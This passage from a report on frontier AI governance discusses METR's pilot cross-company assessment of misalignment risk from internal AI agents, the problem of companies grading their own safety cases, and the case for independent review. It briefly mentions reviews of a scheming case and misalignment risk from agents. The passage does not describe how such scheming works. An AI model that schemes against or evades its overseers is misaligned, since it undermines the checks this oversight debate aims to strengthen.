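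METR has also tried writing a comparative risk assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot covered misalignment risk from AI agents used inside the four companies in the four weeks from 16 February. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

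An outsider wrote this assessment and applied one approach to several companies, which makes it closer to independent review than anything the three frameworks ordinarily require. However, it covered only one type of risk and did not decide whether any company could release a model. It would not have helped with the novice trial, which concerned misuse.

### Can a company judge its own case?

A company can write an excellent safety case without being in a safety case regime, where someone else decides whether the case is good enough. Critics of the frameworks argue that this outside decision matters more than the writing of the case. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". The same objection applies to Google and OpenAI, where outsiders see even less of the written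 argument.

The problem can arise even if everyone is honest. Suppose releasing a model is worth $1 billion to both the company and society, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. Society should want the release only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. But if the company is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, the release makes financial sense for it at any chance below 1%. A company that estimated the risk perfectly but cared only about its own losses would therefore accept up to ten times as much risk as society should.

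Some decisions suggest that the leaders of these companies care about more than money. OpenAI chose the stricter rating for GPT-6 Astra when the evidence was mixed, and Anthropic disclosed failures that nobody outside the company had found. But even well-intentioned people can become too confident in a model after working on it for months. For this reason, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case tried to show that the system was *not* safe.

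Anthropic accepts much of the criticism in principle, since it also wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. It and its critics disagree mostly about what should happen until such third parties exist.

California's SB 53 already requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law. But each developer sets its own thresholds, so a company with weak ones can comply more easily than a company with strong ones.

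The main defence of self-review is that no outside reviewer is ready to take over. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing Risk Reports and calls its own approach an experiment. The standards are also immature. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's data on automated research, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Giving an outsider the final say would not remove that uncertainty. A regulator that fixed its tests too early could also repeat Anthropic's experience with its 2023 policy.

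This is a good argument against a rigid pass mark, but a weaker one against outside review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create the missing reviewers by committing to work with them, which would show demand for their services. Anthropic could also give existing reviewers more freedom. The lack of established reviewers does not explain why Anthropic needed a veto, which it did not use, over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

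Defenders also argue that companies disclose more in flexible reports than in pass-or-fail claims. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a strong reason not to admit it. A Risk Report reduces that pressure, because the company can say the risk is high and carry on. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its models add little to the total. Its August report contained several admissions that an ordinary safety claim would probably have left out, which supports the argument.

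But disclosure does not stop a dangerous release. Williams and Freund worry that a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but still justifies deployment would get much less attention than a pause. In the novice example, Anthropic could publish a frank account of the model's dangers several months after people started using it.

If the company wrote the report and an outsider made the decision, the company would no longer have a conflict of interest over the decision, but it would again have a reason to play down the danger, since an unfavourable report could stop a release. The outsider would therefore need its own access to the model, the test records and the staff. Anthropic, for example, found the training mistake in its pilot report only because METR asked for details that the report left out.
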